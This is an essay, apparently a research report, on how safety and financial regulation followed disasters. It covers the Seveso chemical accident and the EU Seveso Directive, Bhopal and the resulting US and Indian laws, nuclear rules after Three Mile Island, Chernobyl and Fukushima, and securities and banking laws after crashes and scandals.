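On 10 July 1976 a reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA chemical factory in Meda, north of Milan. It burst a safety disc and released a cloud containing dioxin, which is extremely toxic. The cloud drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. The factory belonged to Givaudan, a Swiss company owned by Hoffmann-La Roche.

A chronology from the United Nations University shows how slowly people learned what had happened. On the Sunday, the factory's managers told local officials that a cloud of herbicide had escaped. On the Monday, residents heard that they should not eat vegetables from their gardens. By Wednesday, children had skin problems and small animals were dying. That day, by Roche's own account, Givaudan's technical director told his counterpart at the factory that samples contained dioxin. Givaudan admitted this to the local authorities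 on 19 July, though Roche gives the date as 17 July. The mayor of Seveso learned of it from a television journalist on 20 July. The first 225 people left their homes on 26 July, and the authorities eventually evacuated about 730.

Nobody died in the immediate aftermath. Doctors found 193 cases of chloracne, a skin disease that can leave permanent scars. About 3,300 animals died, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands more. Pregnant women feared that their babies would be deformed, and the health authorities allowed some to have abortions, which were then generally illegal in Italy. The long-term harm was less clear. In 1984 an international committee reported no effects on people apart from chloracne. But researchers who followed the population for 25 years found more deaths than expected from cancers of the blood and lymph system in the two most contaminated zones, according to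 *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"*.

Two earlier accidents in the European Community had killed more people than Seveso without leading to a European law. Williams counts 17 dead in a gas explosion at Feyzin in France in 1966, and 14 at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975. Yet *Lees' Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard engineering handbook, judges that Seveso's effect on continental Europe in some ways exceeded even Flixborough's. The company's concealment probably explains much of this. Everyone can see the harm an explosion does, but families at Seveso lived in a poisoned area for two weeks because the company hadn't told them what was in the air. Officials then realised that they knew just as little about dangerous factories elsewhere.

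### How the Seveso Directive works

The European Commission published a proposal in 1979, and the member states adopted it on 24 June 1982, almost six years after the Seveso accident. A directive requires member states to pass national laws that achieve its aims, and this one needed every government's agreement. *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982) places a general duty on manufacturers to prevent major accidents and limit their effects. The most dangerous sites have further duties, which work in five steps.

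1. **Quantity thresholds.** Annexes to the directive list dangerous substances with an amount for each. A company that holds at least that amount has to meet the stricter requirements. It can't avoid them by splitting its stock between neighbouring plants, because installations less than 500 metres apart count together.
2. **Notification.** The company tells a public authority which substances it has, in roughly what quantities, where the plant is and how many people work there.
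3. **Safety report.** It also describes how a major accident could happen and what it has done to prevent one. The directive treats this as part of the notification, while the British regulations made it a separate written report.
4. **Emergency plans.** The company prepares a plan for the site and gives the authority the information it needs to plan for the surrounding area.
5. **Information to neighbours.** Governments make sure that people who might be affected know what safety measures exist and how to behave in an accident.

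If an accident happens, the company must tell the authority immediately and name the substances as soon as it can. The authority then reports to the Commission, which keeps a register so that other countries can learn from it.

The accident at Seveso, in Italy, created the political demand for these duties, and they addressed the failures there quite closely. But many of the ideas came from the British committee's work after Flixborough. Williams says that Britain took a leading part in the negotiations to get a European law close to its own plans. He worked for the British government and may have exaggerated its influence, but the law clearly resembles those plans.

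The directive is weaker than the rules for new medicines or aircraft, because a company has to explain why its plant is safe but doesn't need the authority's approval to run it. It also took effect slowly. Existing plants had until January 1985 to submit a short declaration and until July 1989 to submit the full information, thirteen years after the Seveso accident.

According to the United Nations University study, if the directive had already applied in 1976, officials would have identified the dioxin sooner and evacuated people faster, though they would have been just as frightened. But Roche accepted blame and paid compensation unusually quickly, which helped the town recover. The study suggests that a company that had complied with every regulation might have denied responsibility and fought the claims in court.

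### Bhopal and the rules India adopted

On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Water or some other contaminant had entered a storage tank and started a reaction, though how it got in is still disputed. Several safeguards then failed. The refrigeration system that should have kept the tank cool was disabled, and the scrubbers that should have neutralised escaping gas were out of action, according to *EPCRA*, an account by the safety company Veriforce. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's Deadliest Industrial Disaster Exposed 500,000 People to Toxic Gas* reports that workers were slow to react because the alarm sounded the same as the one for practice drills, which they heard about 20 times a week. Most people in the crowded settlements outside the plant were asleep.

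Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* puts the immediate deaths at 3,800 or more. SHP's *Bhopal* gives an official toll of 5,295, but reports that survivors' groups estimate more than 25,000 deaths over the years, including 8,000 to 10,000 in the first three days. Amnesty International estimates more than 22,000. The figures differ partly because some include later deaths from illness and partly because records are poor. According to the campaign page *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, Amnesty found no evidence that the Indian government had systematically tried to record gas-related deaths in the 20 years after the leak. More than half a million people breathed the gas. In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million.

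India changed its laws after Bhopal. The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 gave the central government broad powers to set standards, inspect plants and close them. In 1987 Parliament added a chapter on hazardous processes to the Factories Act that requires companies to tell workers and nearby residents about the dangers. Rules issued in 1989 set quantity thresholds for hazardous chemicals and required safety reports and emergency plans, much as the Seveso Directive did.

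Within five years India had something like the European system on paper, but the country that suffered most from a chemical accident did not end up with the strongest protection against another. A safety report protects people only if inspectors have the time and skill to check it and the power to act on what they find. In May 2020 styrene vapour leaked from a plastics factory in Visakhapatnam and killed at least 11 people. The company had told state officials a year earlier that it did not have a valid environmental clearance, and the factory had kept running.

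### Why the United States acted

Bhopal alarmed Americans partly because Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 a different chemical, aldicarb oxime, leaked from the Institute plant. Nobody died, but more than 150 people needed medical attention, according to *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know* (Wolf 1996). The leak made it hard to argue that such accidents happened only in poor countries. *More on EPCRA*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the two events together as the reason for the law that followed.

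Congress passed that law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, on 17 October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. State and local authorities had previously handled the matter, and some had gone quite far. New Jersey, for example, passed its own right-to-know law in 1983. Congress was also already renewing Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste, which gave it a convenient bill to attach the act to.

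Under the Act, local committees plan for chemical emergencies, and companies must report what hazardous chemicals they store and notify officials of dangerous releases. Many factories must also publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they release each year. Congress relied on public pressure and better-prepared fire brigades rather than requiring companies to make their plants safer.

Requirements for the plants themselves came with the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990, almost six years after Bhopal. In October 1989, an explosion had killed 23 workers at a Phillips chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. Congress gave separate instructions to two agencies. It told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, to write rules on process safety. Those rules, issued in 1992, require companies that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to study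 how each process could fail, keep the equipment sound and review any change before making it. Such a review might have prevented the by-pass at Flixborough.

The EPA, which protects people outside the plant, issued its risk-management rule in 1996. The rule requires companies to work out the worst chemical release that could happen, say who would be in its path and describe how they prevent accidents. The first plans were due in June 1999, more than 14 years after Bhopal. The EPA has both tightened and loosened the rule since a fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, in 2013.

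Congress also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990, modeled on the NTSB. The board had no money to operate until the end of 1997 and opened in January 1998. Dating the American response by its statutes would therefore make it look several years quicker than it was.

### What later accidents added in Europe

European governments revised the Seveso Directive five times, and a particular accident lay behind most of the changes.

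| Revision | Accidents behind it | Deaths | Time from accident to law | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands | 2 years | Revised thresholds for some substances |
| 1988 | Basel warehouse fire, 1986 | None | 2 years | Many more storage sites |
| 1996 (Seveso II) | Bhopal and Mexico City, 1984 | Thousands; about 500 | 12 years | Land-use planning and written safety policies |
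| 2003 | Baia Mare and Enschede, 2000; Toulouse, 2001 | None; 23; about 30 | 2 to 4 years | Some mining waste, more fireworks and ammonium nitrate |
| 2012 (Seveso III) | None in particular | None | Not applicable | A new classification of chemicals and more public information |

Water from firefighters' hoses washed mercury and pesticides out of a Sandoz warehouse at Basel and into the Rhine. The pollution killed half a million fish, according to the European Commission's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements*. Switzerland was not a member of the Community, but the river carried the pollution into member countries.

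Controls on building houses too close to dangerous plants were the slowest change to arrive. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996) says that ministers asked for planning controls in 1989, in light of Bhopal and a gas disaster in Mexico City a few weeks before it. In 1992, Williams expected the new directive early the next year. It came in December 1996, 22 years after Watkins and Braine asked the British Parliament for something similar.

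The 2003 revision followed a cyanide spill at a Romanian gold mine in Baia Mare and an explosion at a fireworks store in the Dutch city of Enschede. While the Commission was preparing the revision, a fertiliser factory in Toulouse blew up, and officials considered whether the directive needed further changes as a result, according to EU Monitor. The Commission made its proposal in December 2001 and amended it the following September (Farmer 2012, *Major-accident hazards (COMAH)*).

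This is close to the trial-and-error regulation that Wildavsky favoured. Governments extended the rules to warehouses after a warehouse fire and to more fireworks after a fireworks explosion. But the original directive expressly excluded explosives and mining, so legislators already knew about both and had chosen to leave them to other laws.

### Whether the rules reduced accidents

The European Commission's own figures don't establish its claim that the Seveso directive has significantly reduced the risk of major accidents across the EU. It made the claim in July 2026, on the fiftieth anniversary of Seveso, as Magenta (2026) reported in *Seveso, 50 years on*. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022, when the directive applied to about 11,000 sites. It gives an average of 22 major accidents a year, down from a long-term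 average of just under 30. But the figure of 22 evidently comes from dividing all 87 events in the database by four, and 25 of those were near-misses or other events. The 62 actual major accidents average between 15 and 16 a year.

Even the corrected figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. The Commission counted about 130 major accidents in roughly the first decade of the directive, or 13 a year, but the Community was much smaller then and the law was narrower. Williams believed that companies and governments had failed to report many accidents in those years. Recent counts are incomplete too, because a report can take up to two years to appear. They are also inconsistent, since the Commission reports 40 deaths for 2019 to 2022 in its text, but the deaths in its chart add up to 24.

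By the Commission's count, only one of the 40 people who died was outside the site. That may show that the rules protect neighbours well, but four years is a short period for judging rare, very large accidents. Enforcement had also slipped in some respects. In 2022, authorities had gone at least three years without testing 21 per cent of the emergency plans for the surrounding areas, and many of them blamed the COVID-19 pandemic.

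Nobody has counted accidents at chemical plants as consistently as Langlois and colleagues counted boiler explosions. A researcher could compare sites just above a quantity threshold with similar sites just below it, but those below don't have to report in the same way. In the United States, companies first filed accident histories with the EPA in 1999. These histories covered the previous five years, so they begin after OSHA's rules took effect.

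## Nuclear power: licensing first, then Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

In 1954, before the United States had a nuclear power station, the Atomic Energy Act required companies to get a licence to run one. The first large station started up in December 1957, and by then Congress had also decided who would pay for an accident. No civil reactor had yet had a serious accident, so the rules came first, unlike those for steamboats. But much of what nuclear regulators do today dates from the later accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

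### Why the licences came first

Under a 1946 law, the federal government owned nuclear technology and kept most of the data secret, so companies could build reactors only if Congress allowed it. This made regulation much easier than it had been with steamboats, because Congress was offering companies a new freedom with conditions attached, and no existing industry stood to lose by it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that Congress opened the field to companies mostly for prestige, because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop civil nuclear power first.

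The Act assigned regulation to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made nuclear weapons. A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC could grant while some safety questions were still open. It then needed an operating licence, which the AEC could grant only if the finished plant met every requirement. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the applications.

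After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody had to be persuaded that nuclear technology was dangerous. Scientists also knew something about the effects of smaller doses of radiation, because X-rays and radium had been injuring people since the 1890s. An American committee recommended the first numerical limit on exposure in 1934, and the AEC based its rules for reactor companies on later, stricter limits. The rules came before reactor accidents, but they drew on decades of injuries from other uses of radiation.

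The liability law addressed a gap in insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a bad accident might cost much more. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that without government cover it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois. That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public cover. Senator Clinton Anderson chose that figure rather arbitrarily, since nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Walker and Wellock think the law was largely meant to promote the industry. Still, the companies took the risk of a bad accident seriously before one had ever happened, because they might have to pay for it.

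Anderson used the same bill to tighten licensing after a political row. In 1956 a group of utilities had applied to build an experimental type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The advisory committee thought there was too little information to show that it would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC then granted the permit and refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Anderson's amendments wrote the committee into law, made its licensing reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked the amendments but wanted the insurance in the bill. Some years later, part of the reactor's fuel did melt, without releasing radiation (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*).

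The AEC still had to promote the industry it regulated. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had attacked the conflict of interest for years, and President Nixon, facing an oil crisis, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. No accident prompted the change. The FAA kept a similar dual role for another 22 years.

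### Britain after Windscale

Britain passed its licensing law after an accident. In October 1957 a state-owned reactor that made plutonium for bombs caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Radioactive iodine spread over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities threw away the milk from about 200 square miles. Nobody died at the time, though researchers later estimated that the fire might have caused about 240 cases of cancer.

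A government committee appointed after the Windscale fire recommended an inspectorate for reactor safety. Parliament created a licensing system in July 1959, 21 months after the fire, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale. The law applied to the new power stations that the electricity boards were building. Those stations would have needed rules on safety and insurance anyway, so the fire probably influenced the law less than the dates suggest.

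### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The instruments did not clearly show the leak, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and less than one part in three million of the reactor's radioactive iodine escaped. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. But for several days people feared a hydrogen explosion, and about 144,000 left their homes.

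The Three Mile Island accident was a near-miss that killed nobody. Yet in *Three Mile Island*, Walker (2004) calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

President Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to lead an inquiry. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It faulted the operators, their managers and the NRC. The operators had poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. The commission also judged that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected overall safety. Five years after Congress separated regulation from promotion, some NRC staff evidently still thought of themselves as helping a young industry grow.

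The NRC made most of the resulting changes under powers it already had, and the first came within months. It stopped granting operating licences until February 1980. It expanded a new programme of resident inspectors, who work at a plant permanently, so that every site had at least two. Operators faced stricter training and tests. The NRC also revised its emergency planning rules and set up an office to study malfunctions, because ones similar to those at Three Mile Island had happened at other plants and nobody had passed the information on. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. Critics later blamed stricter regulation for some of the rise in building costs, though utilities had stopped ordering new plants before the accident.

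The accident also strengthened the case for calculating accident probabilities. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed what the NRC calls the world's first full-scale study of this kind in 1975. His team listed events that could start an accident, followed each through the plant's safety systems, and combined the probabilities that those systems would fail. To take an invented example, if a valve stuck open once every 10 years at each reactor and operators misread the problem one time in 50, each reactor would have an accident once in 500 years on average, and a country with 70 reactors would have one about every seven years.

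Critics said Rasmussen had missed many ways an accident could happen, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a small mechanical failure and operator error destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island. Regulators had expected that kind of damage mainly from a break in a large pipe, but Longstreth and colleagues note that Rasmussen's study had identified the right type of risk. The NRC later used the study's method more widely and formally encouraged its use in 1995.

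The electricity companies acted too, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident. INPO inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. The companies had a strong reason to police one another. The NRC had just suspended new licences for all of them because of an accident at one plant, and a second accident might have destroyed the industry.

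### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of a reactor during a test for which they had switched off safety systems. The reactor exploded, and it had no containment building to hold in the radioactive material. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. United Nations agencies and other experts later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die as a result. Other estimates are much higher. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year, and more than 200,000 others had to move later.

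Experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency at first mostly blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident. In 1992 they put much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on poor attitudes to safety throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. The rods meant to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power as they entered the core. Soviet engineers altered the other reactors of the same type.

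The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing about the Chernobyl explosion until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. No general treaty required countries to report such accidents. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation may cross borders, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

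International law rarely moves that fast, but the negotiators could start from voluntary guidelines on both subjects that the IAEA had drawn up after Three Mile Island. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Without the IAEA, governments would first have had to agree, during the Cold War, on where to meet and whose experts to trust.

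Neither convention required anyone to make a reactor safer. The first to do so was the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994. Its members must keep the regulation of nuclear power separate from its promotion, and they report on their own plants and question one another at regular meetings. The latest American report is the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. The convention sets no penalties, so it relies on the risk of embarrassment to make members comply. Plant operators had already founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, with peer inspections modelled on INPO's.

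Chernobyl changed American regulation much less than Three Mile Island had. American reactors were designed differently and had containment buildings, and the NRC was largely an observer. But in a May 1986 poll, 78 per cent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people in Japan. The tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left the area. The Japanese government has attributed one worker's later death from cancer to radiation. The evacuation and the hardship that followed contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, mostly among old people.

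A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The company had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but it had not built defences against one. Japan had joined the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which required it to keep regulation separate from promotion, but years later the regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

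Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, 18 months after the Fukushima accident. Its stricter standards took effect in July 2013 and also apply to existing plants. No reactor restarted under them until August 2015.

Other countries reviewed their own plants. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American operators to prepare for a long loss of power, for example by keeping portable pumps and generators. The European Union tested how its reactors would cope with earthquakes, floods and power cuts, and in 2014 it strengthened its law on regulators' independence. But the IAEA's members agreed only on a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed a binding change to the 1994 convention that would have pushed countries to upgrade existing plants, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

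### Why the responses differed

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from the accident | None | About 30 | None from radiation |
| What inquiries blamed | Training, management and the regulator | Design, operators and Soviet safety culture | Collusion between regulator and company |
| Main national response | Stricter oversight, starting within months | Altered reactors | New regulator after 18 months |
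| New binding treaties | None | Two after 5 months, a third after 8 years | None |

The number of deaths may help explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties, but it can't explain why the United States changed so much after an accident that killed nobody. Where the fallout went seems to matter more. Chernobyl's spread over much of Europe, while the damage at Three Mile Island stayed inside the plant and most of Fukushima's fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific. Governments therefore saw a gap in international law after Chernobyl, but after the other two accidents they mostly saw faults that the country concerned could correct.

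The rules proposed in 1986 were also cheap, because a promise to warn neighbouring countries of an accident costs almost nothing until one happens. The Swiss proposal could have required expensive work on old reactors, and the United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it.

### Do the lessons last?

The recent changes to American regulation are a good test of whether the lessons of an accident last. The NRC had relaxed its oversight once before. Operators complained through the 1980s and 1990s that inspectors concentrated on paperwork and minor faults, and in 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third. In 2000 it adopted a new inspection system that ranks problems by how much they affect safety. Longstreth and colleagues report that both the industry and a former director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, praised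 the change, so lighter regulation isn't necessarily worse.

The current changes go much further. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. On 23 May 2025 President Trump, who wanted more electricity and faster construction, ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months. The following month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. No president had removed a sitting commissioner before, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

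In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38 per cent, though every plant keeps its two resident inspectors. CNN had earlier seen an internal proposal whose deepest cut, 56 per cent, was to inspections of emergency preparedness. Resident inspectors and emergency planning were both major lessons of Three Mile Island, but the resident inspectors have so far lasted better. In July the NRC (2026) also proposed more flexible emergency planning zones, the areas around plants where officials must prepare to protect people.

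The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the inspection cuts by citing 25 years of improving performance and inspections that took many hours and found very little. This is a reasonable argument for moving inspectors to where they find more, but a weaker one for having fewer inspections overall, because the plants achieved that record while the NRC was doing the inspection work it is now cutting. The NRC also told its staff to suspend a scheduled review of its engineering inspections and to hold a revised review 24 months after the new programme begins.

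Several of the changes affect protections older than Three Mile Island. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support their applications with test results from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes, though applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's own requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Another rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the NRC announced that its advisory committee, which Anderson had strengthened in 1957, would focus on new designs and other important safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

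Longstreth and colleagues want faster licensing and support a narrower role for the committee. But they warn that the AEC lost public confidence because it promoted the industry it regulated, and that the NRC must remain visibly independent while the Energy Department promotes new reactors. They prefer targeted adjustments over sweeping change.

Two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, raised the question of cumulative effects in a September letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They counted 27 separate rulemakings under the president's order, including one that would substitute fixed thresholds for the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. They asked the NRC what decline in performance would make it restore a rule it had dropped. Unless the NRC decides this in advance, it may not find out that it has cut too much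 until there is another accident.

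## Finance: new rules after crashes, and their later weakening

People have traded shares and government debt in England for more than 300 years, and in the United States since the 1790s. Both countries have had many crashes and passed many laws on trading, so researchers can count cases instead of relying on a few famous ones. They can also see what happened to the laws once markets recovered.

### Old suspicions and falling prices

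The legal historian Stuart Banner, writing in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), thought computers would not bring new rules for the stock market, because earlier inventions hadn't. In the winter of 1791–92, three express stagecoaches ran daily between New York and Philadelphia, and speculators sent agents back and forth to profit from price differences between the two cities. Speculators were later among the first to use the telegraph and the telephone, but none of this led to a burst of regulation.

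Banner found that most of the major new securities rules in 300 years of English and American history came right after a crash. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792, after a crash that year, and the federal securities Acts of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929.

Banner called this a trend with exceptions, since some crashes led to no regulation and some regulation came without a crash. By his dates, prices fell in six periods in eighteenth-century England, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after all of them except the slide of 1758 to 1762.

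His explanation starts with suspicions as old as the markets. Critics in the 1690s thought that traders manipulated prices and drew money and labour away from useful work. In 1791 Thomas Jefferson complained that ships lay idle while people gambled in stocks. But as long as prices rise or hold steady, too many people are making money for restrictions to win support. When prices fall, many of them become critics, and a law can pass.

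On this account, a crash need not teach anyone anything new about the danger, because it mainly weakens the opposition to rules. This makes early regulation harder in finance than in most industries, since much of the public gets richer as the danger grows during a boom, while the neighbours of a chemical plant don't get richer as it becomes more dangerous.

### Scandals before rules, and rules before scandals

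Banner relied on his own judgement of which laws were major. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, built a much larger record from newspapers, histories and legal sources in 26 countries. It goes back to 1800 where possible and ends in 2015. They counted a company's conduct as a scandal if it looked morally or legally wrong and caused a public outcry. Most cases involved false accounts, bribery, theft or similar misconduct. They left out general financial crises, so their events are closer to exposés of hidden wrongdoing than to crashes.

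They found 2,244 scandals and 1,081 new rules on accounting and investor protection. From 1800 to 1969, the countries together averaged 4.2 scandals and 2.4 new rules a year. From 1970 to 2015, they averaged 33.1 scandals and 14.7 new rules a year. Part of the increase probably comes from better newspaper archives and from countries that entered the sample late.

Two series that both rise over time will look related even if neither affects the other, so Hail and colleagues used a lead-lag test. For each country and year, they recorded whether there were any new scandals and whether there were any new rules. They then tested whether scandals in the previous three years helped to predict a new rule, after allowing for recent rules, the country's income, inflation and lasting differences between countries. They also tested whether past rules helped to predict new scandals.

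Italy's scandals peaked in 1993, after new rules in 1990 to 1992 and before two more in 1995. The scandals may have prompted the later rules, or the earlier rules may have helped produce the scandals, so a study has to test for effects in both directions.

Both tests gave positive results. The table compares a country that had a scandal, or a rule, in each of the previous three years with a country that had none in those years.

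| In each of the previous three years | Chance of a new scandal | Chance of a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one scandal | Up 31 percentage points | Up 6 points |
| At least one rule | Up 12 points | Up 13 points |

Scandals tend to precede rules, but the effect is modest. New rules appeared in 21 per cent of all country-years, and recent rules predicted the next one about twice as well as recent scandals did.

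The effect is also uneven. When Hail and colleagues tested each country separately, scandals predicted new rules in 14 of the 26. They found no link before 1946 or after 1970, though after 1970 scandals and new rules were so common that the test had little to compare. Britain, for example, had only six years without a scandal in that period. The link held in emerging markets but not in developed ones.

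INET, an economic research institute that helped fund the work, reports 230 scandals and 48 rules in the United States, so most of the scandals can't have led to a rule of their own.

A lead-lag test can show that one thing usually comes before another, but not that it causes the other. For example, a stock-market boom might produce frauds and then, a few years later, rules that legislators would have written even without the frauds. The test also can't show whether a proposal already existed when the scandal broke.

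The finding that rules precede scandals is even harder to interpret. Companies may move their misconduct to areas that the new rule doesn't cover, or regulators may fail to enforce the rule. But a rule can also turn accepted conduct into a scandal, which makes the rule look like a failure if it is judged by the number of scandals that follow. For example, American companies once treated bribes to foreign officials as a normal business expense. Congress outlawed them in 1977, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, brought 8 cases in the next ten years and more than 50 within twenty.

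Hail and colleagues admit that they can't separate these explanations. Their conclusion that regulation does not curb corporate misconduct is therefore stronger than their evidence.

### Banking laws in calm years

*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) ranks American financial laws by importance using citations, much as a search engine ranks pages. It finds that the idea that Congress passes major financial laws only in crises fits securities laws strongly, but banking laws far less.

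Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, is more sympathetic to the idea, but her figures are also evidence against it. She used a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation list to identify 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Congress passed ten of them during one of three banking crises or within two years of its end, and fifteen at other times.

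Her crisis periods cover only 21 of those 84 years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often in those periods as in calm years. Each crisis led to at least two laws, and the crisis laws generally contained more regulation than the others. But Congress also passed important banking laws without a crisis.

However, some of the laws passed in calm years loosened the rules. Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that Congress still passes too few laws aimed at preventing financial crises. They blame members' focus on the next election, as well as the kind of lobbying that Wilson described.

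### The Bubble Act, 1720 to 1825

Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which severely restricted the creation of new companies, in June 1720, before one of England's first great stock-market crashes that August and September. The Act is easy to mistake for a response to the crash because both came in the same year. Banner's statement that all English securities regulation of that century followed falling prices is true only if the Act doesn't count as securities regulation.

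*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, describes the origins of the Bubble Act. The South Sea Company had a monopoly on British trade with South America, but it mostly handled government debt and had bribed many politicians. Its shares rose from £120 in January 1720 to about £550 in early June. By then, many new companies, some of them fraudulent, were competing for investors' money.

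The South Sea Company pushed for a law to stop the new companies. The Bubble Act required Parliament's approval to form a joint-stock company (one owned by many shareholders) and barred existing companies from doing business outside their charters. The Attorney General then prosecuted three of the new companies, which set off a panic that brought down the South Sea Company's shares too.

After the crash Parliament expelled several members and confiscated the directors' profits, but it kept the Act. Dagher thinks only the new hostility to finance can explain why a law written to keep a bubble going stayed in force for a century. In 1734 Parliament also restricted short sales and trading in futures and options.

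The next great boom came in the early 1820s, in Latin American bonds and mining shares. One promoter raised a £600,000 loan for a country he had invented. Some legislators wanted to enforce the Bubble Act more strictly, but many members of Parliament had invested in the new companies or sat on their boards. They resisted, and Parliament repealed the Act in June 1825, over the Lord Chancellor's objections. A full panic began late that year, and by the end of 1826 nearly 10 per cent of English banks had failed.

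The repeal was also not a response to the crash of the same year. Parliament responded to the crash in 1826 by loosening a restriction. It allowed banks with more than six partners to operate more than 65 miles from London, because legislators thought larger banks would be better able to survive a run.

### Ten booms and busts

Dagher found a similar cycle in most of the ten episodes he studied, which run from the South Sea Bubble to the American, Irish and Spanish crises of 2008. During the boom, governments loosened financial rules, supervised banks less closely and often subsidised borrowing. After the crash, they tightened the rules and set up new agencies, usually under new leaders. Some of the new rules disappeared in the next boom. Rules adopted after a disaster can also be weakened without a new law. In the 1980s, Japan had so few bank inspectors that they could examine each bank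 only once every two or three years.

Sweden in the 1990s fits the pattern of crash, new rules and later weakening least well. It had lifted controls on lending in the 1980s, and a property boom followed. When the boom ended, the seven largest banks lost the equivalent of about 12 per cent of the country's annual output. But Dagher found little evidence that supervision had weakened during the boom or that private interests had dictated the changes. After the crash Sweden tightened its oversight of banks and went on liberalising the economy. Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption protected it from the usual cycle, though he notes that an unsustainable exchange-rate policy caused much of the crisis.

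The main weakness of his study is that he chose episodes that ended badly, so he can't say how often governments loosen the rules without a crash. *Regulation, Financial Crises and Liberalization Traps* cites a figure with the same problem, from research that found liberalisation came before about 70 per cent of the banking crises in one sample.

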